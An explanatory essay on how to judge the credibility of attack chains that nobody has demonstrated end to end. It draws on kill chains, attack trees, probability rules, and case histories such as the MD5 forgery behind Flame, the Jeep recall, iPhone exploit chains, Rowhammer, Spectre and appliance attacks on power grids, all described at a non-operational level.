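# Judging the credibility of attack chains no one has demonstrated end to end

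## What is an undemonstrated attack chain, and how do analysts describe one?

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attacker to reach a goal. Security analysts use the term mostly for computer intrusions, but the same reasoning applies to theft, fraud or sabotage. Some chains are known to work because an attacker or a test team has completed them from start to finish. In many others, each step has worked separately, but nobody has combined them. Analysts still have to judge these undemonstrated chains because the first demonstration might be a real attack.

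In an invented example, a small museum keeps a gold coin in a safe. To steal it, a thief would have to get through a side door after closing time, cross a gallery that has a motion sensor, open the safe, and leave before the night guard's next round. Nobody has ever done all four in a row, but people have done each step, or something close to it, separately. A locksmith has opened a lock of the same make on a workbench. A technician has crossed a test room without setting off a sensor of the same model. A safe engineer has opened an identical safe in forty minutes, with good light and a trolley of tools. A former guard has slipped out through the side door between two rounds.

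The sensor's blind spot is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. The technician's way of crossing the room is an exploit, a working technique (in computing, often a program) that uses a vulnerability. The crossing itself was a proof of concept, which is a demonstration, usually in a laboratory, that one step or exploit works. If thieves were already using the trick in museums, security people would call it an exploit "in the wild", meaning that attackers use it against real targets.

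Suppose a consultant reads the four results and tells the museum that a thief could take the coin. That is a composition argument, an inference about the whole chain from evidence about its separate steps. An end-to-end demonstration, in which a team carries out every step in order and each step uses the real result of the one before, would be much stronger evidence. The last condition matters here. If the guard comes round every thirty minutes, taking forty minutes to open the safe is too slow, however often the engineer repeats it in the workshop. And the technician crossed the test room empty-handed, so nobody knows how the sensor responds to a trolley.

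### The kill chain

The best-known model for dividing a computer attack into steps is the intrusion kill chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, set it out as a series of phases, any of which a defender may interrupt. The name comes from US military targeting doctrine, where the phases are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and a failure at any point stops the whole process.

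Lockheed Martin's kill chain has seven phases. In reconnaissance, the intruders research and choose their targets. In weaponization, they combine an exploit with a remote-access program in something they can send, often an ordinary-looking document. Delivery gets it to the target; between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks. In exploitation, the intruders' code runs, through a software flaw or a user's mistake. Installation leaves a backdoor on the machine. In command and control, the machine contacts a server that the intruders run, which gives them hands-on access. Only after these six phases do the intruders take actions on objectives, usually copying data out.

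The intruders must get through every phase, so a single working defence anywhere in the sequence stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three malicious emails that the incident team caught in March 2009. The first two, a day apart, exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader that Adobe had acknowledged but not yet patched. The third, almost three weeks later, had a different sender, different recipients and different bait (celebrities without make-up instead of a missile defence conference), and it exploited a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders had kept the same backdoor, installer and control server. The defenders had recorded all of these from the earlier emails and stopped the third attempt too, so none of the three reached the seventh phase.

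That is good but limited evidence for the claim, because one defence stops one attempt, and these intruders were well-funded groups that come back for years and adjust each time. In another of the paper's examples, which spans seven months, intruders returned with new packaging and a new delivery route. Defences that had worked three months earlier missed them, but a different defence stopped them. Hutchins and colleagues therefore recommend defences in every phase.

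Lockheed Martin's analysts built the model to organise defence. Its main working tool is a grid with the phases down one side and six kinds of response along the other (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy). An empty cell marks a gap that a security manager might spend money on. The grid contains no probabilities. Hutchins and colleagues do write about predicting future intrusions, but only in the sense that the more often an intruder has reused a tool or server, the more confidently defenders can expect to see it again.

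The Lockheed Martin method also reasons in the opposite direction from a composition argument. An analyst who catches an intrusion in its sixth phase can assume that the first five succeeded, because the intruder is already inside. With an undemonstrated chain, the analyst argues from the steps to an event that nobody has seen. The method comes closest to this in what it calls synthesis, where analysts who have blocked a malicious email work out what the rest of the attack would have done, but even then they have the attacker's own program to take apart. Filling in all seven phases for a hypothetical attack shows that the analyst has thought about each one, which is useful, but it adds no evidence that the attack would work.

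### Attack trees

A kill chain is a single line, and most targets have more than one way in. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching below, joined by AND and OR. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the method to a wide readership with the example of opening a safe. Schneier (1998), in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, his patent on the idea, had already put an illustrative price on every branch:

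- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Cut it open: $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Get the installer to fit it badly: $100,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Threaten the person: $20,000
      - Bribe the person: $60,000
      - Blackmail the person: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
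        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000
        - Get the person to say the combination: $40,000

The analyst researches costs only for the leaves, the entries with nothing below them, and calculates the rest. An OR node represents alternatives, so it costs as much as its cheapest child. An AND node, such as eavesdropping, represents steps that are all necessary, so it costs the sum of its children, in this case $60,000. The cheapest way to learn the combination is a $20,000 threat, but cutting the safe open costs $10,000, so that is the cost of the goal.

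The analyst works out feasibility from the leaves up in much the same way, first marking each leaf possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In the 1999 article's version of the safe example, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing its owner, so the defender knows to work on those.

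The tree also shows how much a countermeasure raises the cost of the cheapest attack. In the article (which has the prices of the bribe and the threat the other way round), the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Schneier supposes that the owner of the safe pays the employee better, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs is now cheaper than the bribe.

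The AND rule needs care when judging an undemonstrated chain, because it treats the parent as possible whenever every child is possible and has no input for whether the children work together. The composition argument is therefore built into the arithmetic. In the eavesdropping branch, for example, the $60,000 total makes sense only if the employee says the combination in the conversation the thief is listening to, and neither leaf records that condition. An analyst who thought of the condition could add it as a third leaf.

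Attack trees can also miss branches, as Schneier acknowledged. His patent allows for nodes labelled "unknown attack", with a value that depends on how long the analyst has spent looking for other attacks. He puts these only under OR nodes, as extra ways in. He also suggests drawing branches for attacks that are not yet possible, such as swapping a firm's backup tapes for doctored ones, so that the analysis is ready if they become possible. A tree can therefore contain a complete attack chain that nobody could carry out when it was drawn.

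Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software engineers, is less enthusiastic about attack trees. He argues that an analyst cannot know how many branches a node should have, and so cannot know when the tree is finished. His example is a safe whose designers never considered an attack with liquid nitrogen and a hammer. He also complains that authors are inconsistent about AND, OR and the order of steps. He shows an outline, modelled on published trees about attacks on elections, in which "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" appear under "attack voting equipment". The attacker needs both, in that order, but a reader cannot tell this from the outline. Later formal work has dealt with some of these problems. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) distinguishes static trees from dynamic ones, which have an additional gate, SAND, for steps that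 must happen in sequence. The analyst still has to find out whether the first step leaves the attacker in a position to start the second.

### MITRE ATT&CK

Kill chains and attack trees give analysts a structure but not the specific steps to fill it. Many take their steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe tactics as an intruder's short-term goals, such as getting hold of passwords, and techniques as the means of achieving them. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in the section on business networks as of October 2026, and the catalogue as a whole covers 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns.

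ATT&CK's editors want observed behaviour, and they draw mostly on public reports of real incidents. Strom and colleagues describe four grades of evidence that a technique is in use: public reports, non-public reports, circumstantial signs of use that people cannot easily collect or share, and no reports at all. The editors can choose to include a technique with no reports if professional testers have published research on it, because attackers have been known to adopt published techniques. So an entry in ATT&CK is usually a step that some real intruder has taken.

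Strom and colleagues criticise high-level models, including the kill chain, for failing to convey how one action relates to another, and they present ATT&CK as the remedy. But eight years later Cunningham and Robbins (2026), also at MITRE, point out in *Attack Flow* that a list of techniques from an intrusion does not show what enabled each next step. Their tool, also called Attack Flow, links the techniques into a sequence with conditions and decision points. They had in mind investigators reconstructing a real break-in, who can look for the connections in the evidence. An analyst who picks five techniques from ATT&CK and writes them down in a plausible order has no such evidence, even if intruders have used all five. Some researchers have nonetheless built numerical models on top of ATT&CK.

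### Two formulas

The first formula gives the probability that a whole chain succeeds:

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each term after the first is the conditional probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that each of the museum's four specialists succeeds nine times out of ten in their own workshop. Multiplying those rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. But the formula requires their success rates on the night, not in the workshop. The chance of getting through the door might still be 0.9, but the chance of crossing the gallery with a trolley might be 0.6, of opening the safe in the dark before the guard returns 0.5, and of getting out again 0.9. The product is then about 24 percent.

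Multiplying the probabilities can also give too low a figure. Suppose that half of all thieves can get through the door, and that the same half, those with a friend on the museum's staff, can get past the sensor. Multiplying a half by a half gives 25 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent, because every thief who can get through the door can also get past the sensor.

The other formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent routes works:

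P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − P(route 1)) × (1 − P(route 2)) × …

The attacker fails only if every route fails. If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of success, all three fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the attacker has about a 49 percent chance of getting in. Routes are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. If all three instead worked only when the guard was asleep, and always worked then, the attacker's chance would be 20 percent.

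It is tempting simply to add up the routes, and Schneier's patent recommends addition for independent OR branches. His own illustrative figures show why that is wrong. He gives cutting the safe open an 80 percent chance of success and picking the lock 70 percent, which add up to 150 percent. The formula above gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94 percent. Addition is correct only for routes that cannot both succeed, and it is a fair approximation when all the probabilities are very small. (For AND branches the patent has the rule right: multiply if the steps are independent, and use conditional probabilities if they are not.)

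Applying the two formulas to every branch of the patent's safe gives a thief who tries everything about a 98 percent chance of opening it. That figure applies to a thief who can keep coming back and whose failures neither alert anyone nor use anything up. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* lists the probability of the single most likely attack among the typical measures of security, and for this safe it is 80 percent. A thief with one night and one set of tools has roughly an 80 percent chance.

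The inputs are usually less exact than the arithmetic. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for assessing the security of a system, applies probability rules of this kind to attack trees, starting from verbal grades such as "moderate", which means an attack is as likely to happen as not. *strideSEA* also warns that every predictive method, including attack trees, rests on assumptions.

### Levels of demonstration

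Evidence for a chain comes in degrees, and five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What someone has done | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Argued on paper | Described the steps and given reasons why they should work | That any of the steps works |
| One step shown | Made one step work in a test | The other steps, any of which may be the hard one |
| All steps shown separately | Made every step work, in different tests | That the steps fit together on one target, in order and in the time available |
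| Whole chain shown in a laboratory | Carried out an end-to-end demonstration | That it works on a live target, with defenders who notice and respond |
| Whole chain used in the wild | Reached the goal against a real target | That it would work again, elsewhere, or for a less skilled attacker |

The museum's coin is on the third row, and moving it to the fourth would take one team, a replica gallery and an evening. The same move can cost much more for computer attacks. In October 2025, for example, Apple announced that it would pay outside researchers up to $2 million for a complete chain that compromises a device remotely without any action by its owner. It pays less for single components, or for several that the researcher cannot link together. Apple's operating systems also contain Target Flags, and a researcher who captures one proves that they reached a particular degree of control.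 The top rewards apply only to attacks on current hardware and software, which removes a common doubt about laboratory results, that the test target was out of date. Apple evidently values laboratory proof even before an attack has been seen in the wild. It will pay up to $1 million for an attack over short-range radio, though it has never observed a real one that worked purely that way without the user doing anything.

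MITRE publishes its own scale in ATLAS, its companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define three grades of "technique maturity". A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) or on a realistic AI system, and realized if a real attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades and prioritize threats. The grades apply only to single techniques, so a chain made entirely of realized techniques could still belong in the third row of the table if nobody had ever used them together.

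Evidence about use in the wild, the last row of the table, is also incomplete. According to Strom and colleagues, the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. When an analyst writes that nobody has carried out a chain, the public record can support only the claim that nobody is known to have done so. Someone may already have used a chain on the third row and had no reason to report it.

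## How often have separately proven steps been joined in a real attack?

Attackers have joined separately proven steps more than once, and in the best-documented case they did so about fourteen months after researchers announced a working chain. The overall rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody seems to keep a list of every chain researchers have proposed and what became of each. Analysts have only a handful of dated histories and some good statistics on single vulnerabilities.

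| Attack | First step shown in public | Whole chain shown by researchers | Use in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging certificates with MD5 | 2004 | 2008 | 2010, discovered in 2012 |
| Taking over a car remotely | 2010 | 2011, and again in 2015 | None known at the time of the 2015 recall |
| Operation Triangulation (iPhones) | Not before its use | Not before its use | For about four years, discovered in 2023 |
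| Rowhammer (computer memory) | 2014 | 2015, and many times since | None confirmed |
| Spectre (processors) | 2018 | 2018 | None confirmed |

### MD5, 2004 to 2012

MD5 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. To sign a file digitally, the signer signs its fingerprint rather than the file itself. If two different files have the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is therefore equally valid on the other. This matters most for certificate authorities, the companies that sign certificates stating who owns a website, because browsers trust their signatures. An attacker who could get an authority to sign a harmless certificate, then move the signature to a harmful one with the same fingerprint, could impersonate a bank.

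Cryptographers had pointed out weaknesses in MD5 in 1993, but Xiaoyun Wang presented the first collisions only in August 2004, at a conference in Santa Barbara. That December the security researcher Dan Kaminsky circulated a paper arguing that the danger was obscure but not purely theoretical. Ruiu (2004), in *Re: MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, replied on a security mailing list that Kaminsky's scenario was neat and worth considering, but thought it "remains a theoretical concern" because nobody had published a general way of producing collisions. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the step that would have made the collisions useful to a criminal was missing.

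Researchers worked out the remaining steps over the next four years. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues made a pair of certificates that could share a signature, but both named the same owner, so an attacker would gain little by swapping them. In 2007 Marc Stevens, then a master's student, found a way to make the owners different. The attacker still had to predict certain details that the certificate authority would fill in, which people thought would be hard, according to *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008).

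In July 2008 the seven members of that team started looking for a real authority to try it on. They collected more than 100,000 certificates and found six authorities that had issued MD5 ones that year. A single company, RapidSSL, accounted for 97 percent of the 9,000 or so MD5 certificates in the sample, and its automated system turned out to be regular enough for the team to guess the details. Attempts on three weekends failed because of timing. On the fourth, at the start of November, the team succeeded, having spent $657 on certificates and borrowed more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for the computation. They now had a forged certificate authority that all common browsers would accept, and with it they could have impersonated any website. (They had deliberately given it an expiry date in 2004, so that nobody could misuse it.)

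The team announced this on 30 December, and Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, immediately stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates. Microsoft (2008) also advised certificate authorities to drop MD5, but told customers that the news did not increase their risk significantly. It considered attacks "very unlikely" at that point because the researchers had not published the mathematics needed to repeat theirs, and Microsoft knew of no real attacks.

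In May 2012, security companies announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that could spread by posing as a Windows update. It carried a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, which its makers had obtained using an MD5 collision. Trail of Bits' *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) calls this the first such attack discovered in the wild. CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where Stevens worked by then, apparently dates the forgery to February 2010. That is five and a half years after the first collisions and about fourteen months after the 2008 announcement, and the forgery went unnoticed for another 27 months.

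Microsoft had banned MD5 for certificate authorities from 15 January 2009, but had overlooked one of its own licensing services that still used it. Sotirov and colleagues had mentioned software signing as a possible target in 2008 but hadn't investigated it. The attackers' chain exploited the same weakness in MD5 as the one researchers had demonstrated, but it targeted software signing instead of websites. An analyst who asked only whether websites were now safe would have missed it.

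Microsoft's reliance on secrecy also looks unwise in hindsight. Stevens analysed Flame's collision expecting to find the method that his team had finally released in June 2009, but he found an unknown variant. It required world-class cryptanalysis, and somebody may well have been developing it before the release. Sotirov and colleagues had warned that others might already have the same skills, though they stressed that they had no sign of it. However, Microsoft was describing the situation in December 2008, and no public evidence shows that anyone could have carried out the attack that month. The researchers also wrongly believed that MD5 signatures were no longer in use when they released their programs. CWI acknowledges that from then on, the route through Microsoft's licensing service was open to any knowledgeable attacker.

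### Cars, 2010 to 2015

In May 2010, researchers from the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington presented experiments on a complete car. After connecting to its internal network, they could interfere with the engine and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. UCSD Center for Networked Systems' *CNS Researchers Identify Potential Network Security Risks of Modern Automobiles* warned that such problems could only get more serious as cars gained computers and wireless connections. Critics replied that an attacker would first need physical access to the car, and that someone with that access could simply cut the brake lines.

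The researchers accepted this criticism and went back to see whether an attacker needed to be at the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues reported taking complete control of a mass-production sedan without touching it. They got in through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, the hands-free phone system and the car's own mobile connection. They also demonstrated everything needed to steal the car or listen to conversations inside it. They tested only one model. They thought some of the attacks would probably work on other models from the same manufacturer, but left that question open.

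Although that should in principle have answered the objection about physical access, the manufacturers raised it again in 2013, when Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. IT World Canada reported that the manufacturers said this could not count as a hack because the pair had wired their controls, an old Nintendo game controller, into the cars. In a press article that Mercier copied to a mailing list, Toyota's safety manager, John Hanson, said the whole industry was concentrating on remote wireless attacks. He said Toyota tested its cars against those attacks and "we believe our systems are robust and secure".

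His argument was weak but had some merit, because nobody outside Toyota had shown that its wireless defences would fail. By 2013 researchers had shown remote entry on one car and detailed control of two others through a wired connection. Concluding from these results that somebody could drive a stranger's Prius off the road meant combining findings from different manufacturers' cars, with different software and wireless equipment. The carmakers had less reason to treat the wired experiment as irrelevant, because it showed how much damage an intruder could do if the wireless defences failed.

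In July 2015 Miller and Valasek carried out the whole attack on one car. During a test drive for *Wired* magazine, they took over a Jeep Cherokee wirelessly through its entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes. The Jeep ended up in a ditch. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* quotes Miller as saying that the big difference from their earlier work was that this one "allowed remote attack". Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, first said it would offer a software update to the owners of 471,000 vehicles. Within days, under pressure from government safety regulators, it recalled 1.4 million.

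Fiat Chrysler also said, in a statement quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*, that no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles had occurred in the real world. The company mentioned no complaints or warranty claims in its filings with the regulator. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, noted that the attacker needed access to the Sprint mobile network and that the cars had safety systems that would reduce, but not completely prevent, the attack's effects.

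The recall came five years after the first full-car experiment and four years after the first remote one, with no known victims. The Jeep demonstration proved much the same general point as the 2011 work. But the researchers named the model and demonstrated the attack on a highway, and a journalist wrote about it. These circumstances probably did more than the technical advance to bring about the recall.

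### Phones, 2019 to 2026

Modern phones are designed so that one flaw is rarely enough to compromise them. An intruder who gets into the messaging app or the browser still has to break out of it, take over the operating system, and get past protections in the hardware. Attacks on phones therefore almost always combine flaws, and investigators have caught several complete chains.

Operation Triangulation is the most thoroughly described case. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), researchers at the Moscow security company Kaspersky, presented the full analysis on 27 December 2023. The attackers sent an invisible iPhone message that installed spyware without any action by the owner. The chain used four zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer when attackers begin using them. Schneier's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* quotes an account that says the campaign lasted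 four years and infected "dozens if not thousands" of iPhones, many of them belonging to Kaspersky staff. Larin and colleagues, whose company had by then reported more than thirty zero-days found in real attacks, called it the most sophisticated chain they had seen.

One of the four steps relied on a feature of Apple's chips that the phone's own software never used. Larin and colleagues could not work out how the attackers had learned of it. An outside analyst in 2020 could not have drawn this chain as an attack tree, let alone estimated its chances of success, because one necessary step became public only after attackers had used it.

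A newer case provides better evidence of what happens to a chain after it is built. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits and five complete chains, covering iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, in an attack by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer, a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia was using the same kit on visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones from any country and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

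Outsiders don't know how the Coruna kit changed hands, though Google thinks there must be an active second-hand market. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) reports that Kaspersky later found part of Coruna to be an updated version of an exploit from Triangulation. When Google's report appeared, the two campaigns were known to share some vulnerabilities. Larin did not think that was enough to show a common origin, but the code later convinced him. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on another iPhone chain, DarkSword, which several groups of attackers had adopted.

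The iPhone exploit kit Coruna kept working for one group after another because its builders had already joined the exploits together. Google found the exploits neatly connected and extensively documented, so later users may not have needed to understand them. The kit did not work on the latest iPhone software, and it stopped running if the owner had turned on Apple's Lockdown Mode.

### Attacks that have stayed in the laboratory

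Rowhammer is the obvious counterexample. By repeatedly reading the same places in a computer's memory, a program can change data stored nearby that it should not be able to change. Researchers first published the effect in 2014, and *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) lists later attacks that start from ordinary programs, from web pages and over networks, and adds one that works through an external port. In July 2025 a team at the University of Toronto extended the effect to the memory of graphics processors, and work published in April 2026 used it to reach the rest of the computer. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes one of the 2026 researchers as saying that the result is "complete compromise of the machine". Two of the three attacks published around then require a protective feature to be off, as it is by default on many machines, and the third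 works even with the feature on.

In twelve years, no one has publicly confirmed a Rowhammer attack on a real victim. A brief summary of Kaspersky's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6* also lists no known use of the three 2026 attacks it covers, but this is weak evidence.

Part of the reason may be that Rowhammer is unreliable. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, ran the best available tools on 822 computers and collected 1,006 sets of results. Only 12.5 percent of the sets contained any changed data. Earlier studies had mostly used small samples of memory modules, so they could show that the effect existed but not how common it was. A criminal who wants to break into many machines is unlikely to want a method that fails on most of them, especially when a stolen password is cheaper. The low rate does not much reassure Heckel and colleagues, who think that overcoming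 each of the technical difficulties they identify could double the number of susceptible systems.

Spectre has a similar history. Researchers announced this family of flaws in January 2018. It affects almost all modern processors and lets one program learn secrets belonging to another. Manufacturers released fixes quickly, but researchers have kept finding ways around them. Most prominently, *VMScape*, a paper from ETH Zurich, showed in September 2025 that a customer of a cloud service could read data from the software meant to keep customers apart. The closest thing to real-world use came in 2021, when security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on a public malware-scanning site. They seem to have come from a commercial toolkit for professional testers, and nobody linked them to a victim. Up to the end of 2025, no investigator had publicly confirmed an attack that relied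 on Spectre.

The lack of known victims doesn't show that these attacks have never been used outside the laboratory. In January 2012 the MD5 attack had no known victims either, despite more than seven years of published research and an impressive demonstration, but the forged certificate was already almost two years old. The lack of known victims is especially weak evidence for Spectre, because its discoverers said at the outset that an attack would leave no trace in ordinary logs.

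### What share of vulnerabilities do attackers use?

The best statistics come from work on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next thirty days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues compared the 192,035 vulnerabilities then listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue, with alerts between July 2016 and December 2022 from organisations that monitor networks and run decoys. They found attempts to exploit 12,243 of the vulnerabilities, or 6.4 percent. An earlier study by some of the same people, *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), found a rate of 5.5 percent among about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018.

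A count based on public reports of attacks gives a lower figure. In *2024 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*, the security company VulnCheck (2025) found 768 vulnerabilities that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2024. About 1 percent of the vulnerabilities published that year had such a report. Much of the gap comes from the method, because network monitors detect attempts that no one would write about, and a vulnerability published in November has had little time to be attacked by December.

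Both methods can miscount exploited flaws. Monitoring systems record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they count attacks on decoys the same as attacks on real systems, so a flaw can qualify as exploited even if only decoys were attacked. They also usually detect an attack only if they have already been set up to recognise it, so a new method used against twenty carefully chosen people will probably not appear in the data. These figures also largely predate the use of AI models to find flaws in bulk, which could change both the number of flaws published and the share that attackers use.

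An analyst can reasonably conclude from this that most published vulnerabilities never see a known attack, and can start from a rate of a few percent when nothing else is known about a vulnerability. The rate is much less useful for judging chains, because real attackers choose flaws that fit together. Cubing 6.4 percent gives odds of about one in 3,800 for a chain of three vulnerabilities, but this assumes that the attacker picks three entries from the catalogue at random. Attackers also use flaws that aren't in the catalogue. In Google's preliminary list, 11 of Coruna's 23 exploits had no CVE number.

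### Reading the record

People remember the attacks that succeeded. The story of MD5 is famous largely because it ended in a real attack, Flame. SHA-1, the hash function that replaced MD5 in many systems, gets less attention. Sotirov and colleagues reported in 2008 that experts thought it would probably be broken soon too. The first public collision came only in 2017, from CWI and Google, and no attack comparable to Flame is known to have followed. If an analyst's examples are mainly attacks that happened, almost any list of proven steps will look like the beginning of one.

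Secret attacks distort the record in the opposite direction, and they are probably the larger problem for the most serious chains. Flame's forgery went unnoticed for more than two years and Triangulation for about four. Both were discovered by chance. Triangulation's attackers had spied on a company that analyzes spyware, and the attack might have stayed secret longer if they had chosen their victims more carefully. The number of such chains found so far is a minimum, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

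The effect of warnings is harder to correct for, because a good warning can prevent the attack that would have proved it right. After 2008 the commercial certificate authorities gave up MD5, and Flame's makers got their forged certificate from the one service known to have kept using it. That is about as close to a controlled comparison as this subject offers, but it is one case, and spies who wanted to fake a Windows update might have targeted Microsoft anyway. The Jeep recall allows no comparison, because the update fixed the flaw before anyone could learn whether criminals would have used it within a year or never found a way to make money from it.

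A fix may explain why no attack followed the Jeep warning, though someone scoring old predictions would probably mark the warning as a false alarm. But a fix can't be assumed to explain every absence of attacks. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections against Rowhammer, so repairs alone can't explain why it has no known victims. Attackers may avoid it because it is unreliable or because easier methods exist, or they may have used it without being detected.

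## When does a list of proven steps overstate the danger?

A list of proven steps overstates the danger when the tests left out something the attacker would run into. That could be a safety device, a difference between two test set-ups, the work of getting access, or a defender who reacts. All four come up in a debate among engineers about whether hackers could black out a country by switching on its air conditioners. Three teams published on nearly the same attack between 2018 and 2022, and each stated its assumptions, so an outsider can see why they disagree.

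### Household appliances and the power grid

Grids have no practical way to store electricity on a large scale, so generators must match demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the supply falls below its normal level (60 hertz in North America, 50 in most other places). If it falls too far, automatic switches disconnect the generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse. A jump in demand can also overload transmission lines. When one disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn (a cascading failure).

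Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, asked what would happen if an attacker took over a large number of internet-connected heaters, ovens and air conditioners and switched them on together. They had some reason to ask, because the operators of the Mirai botnet had already hijacked about 600,000 cameras, video recorders and routers and used them to overwhelm websites, and an air conditioner draws far more power than a camera.

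The most alarming result came from a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A 1 percent rise in demand, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86 percent of the load lost power. In a much smaller model, a rough representation of western North America's grid, a 30 percent rise disconnected every generator.

The 86 percent figure comes from 2008, the worse of the paper's two test days, so quoting it alone overstates the danger. When Soltan and colleagues applied the same 1 percent rise to the Polish grid as it stood in 2004, only one line failed and nobody lost power. A rise ten times larger caused only 11 line failures, though 46 percent of the load lost power. They concluded that the outcome depends heavily on the state of the grid at the time.

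A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise with better data. A grid operator had given them a model of a real North American regional system with more than 5,000 buses, the points where lines meet, on condition that they did not name the system. They added the grid's automatic protections and the time each one takes to act. The 2018 simulation had removed a line as soon as its load exceeded its rated capacity. On a real grid, an overloaded line heats up and sags but usually keeps working for a while, and operators may use the extra capacity in an emergency.

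The most important protection was under-frequency load shedding. When the frequency drops to a set threshold, the system automatically cuts off preselected groups of customers (never hospitals) so that the remaining demand matches the supply. These customers lose power, but the generators keep running.

With this in the model, a 1 percent rise in demand, which would now take about 822,000 air conditioners, did not trigger any protection. A 10 percent rise, or more than 8 million air conditioners, made the system shed 5 percent of its load, after which the frequency stabilised and no further lines overloaded. Only a 30 percent rise, or about 24 million air conditioners, split the grid into islands, regions running at different frequencies. Even then the whole system did not black out, although load shedding reached 25 percent and the divided grid would have been more vulnerable to the next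 fault.

Huang and colleagues said they were surprised that 1 percent could have brought down the Polish model. Operators have to run their grids so that the loss of any one component does no serious harm, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the model did not meet this standard. In Texas, the standard means keeping about 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1 percent of the state's peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. An analyst could have raised this good objection without running a simulation. Power stations break down without warning, so a grid that collapses after a 1 percent surprise would probably have collapsed already without an attack.

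But the reassuring result also depended on assumptions. Huang and colleagues assumed that every protective device would work as intended, though they acknowledged that some past blackouts began because a misconfigured device did not. They simulated only a short period after each attack. They also spread the hijacked appliances evenly across the grid, reasoning that an attacker who could break into one brand of air conditioner would break into as many as possible.

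In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) dropped the assumption of even spread. They first confirmed the 2019 finding that evenly spread attacks rarely succeed. Then they simulated an attacker who uses knowledge of the grid's state to plan the attack. Two versions of this attack succeeded in 91 and 67 percent of cases. Cardenas worked on both papers, and Huang and Baldick read an early version of the new one.

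They got these rates on standard test grids with 9 and 39 nodes, and again assumed that the attacker already had the botnet. The attacker also needed accurate information. An average error of 5 percent reduced the weaker version's performance by about 26 percent. When Shekari and colleagues changed the rules for load shedding, the 39-node grid recovered from an attack that would otherwise have brought it down, although they wanted more analysis before recommending the change.

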